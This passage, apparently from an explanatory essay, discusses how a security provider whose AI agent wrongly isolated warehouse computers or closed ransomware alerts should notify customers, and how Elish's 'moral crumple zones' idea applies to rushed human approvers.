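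Other customers may be exposed to the same fault. In the warehouse case, the provider should search for every computer isolated under the faulty rule, release the healthy ones and notify the toolmaker. In the ransomware case, it should reopen alerts that the agent closed after an empty search, starting with those about servers and service accounts. The provider needs to tell customers about the fault before it finishes the full review. A first notice can name the fault, the dates and the systems to check, and leave the cause for later.

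Lawyers may advise a provider against warning customers about a wrong decision, because hundreds of customers with the same contract could use the warning as evidence. Staying silent is also risky, since a customer with an intruder still active in its systems could suffer a much larger loss and later discover that the provider knew. The contract can specify that a prompt warning is not an admission of liability.

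### The approver who only absorbs blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

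When an analyst has 90 seconds per request, can't see what a machine is used for, and gets a warning for slowing the queue, their approval adds almost no protection for the customer, but it lets the provider name the analyst in the incident report. By that argument, an honest provider would let the software act alone and take responsibility for the result.

People usually argue that somebody must be answerable for a wrong decision. If the customer, the toolmaker, the model supplier and the provider are all responsible for a mistake, each can blame another, and nobody fixes the cause. A named person can explain the decision and may take it more seriously.

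That reply doesn't show that the person responsible should be the last analyst to click. The manager who set the 90-second limit had more control over the outcome, as did whoever let the agent close alerts about service accounts. The record should name both. It is fair to hold an analyst responsible for an approval when they had the evidence, enough time to read it, and the authority to refuse without being punished for the delay. The company should answer to the customer in every case. The suits described here are against companies, and an analyst is unlikely to be able to pay for the losses from a stopped warehouse.
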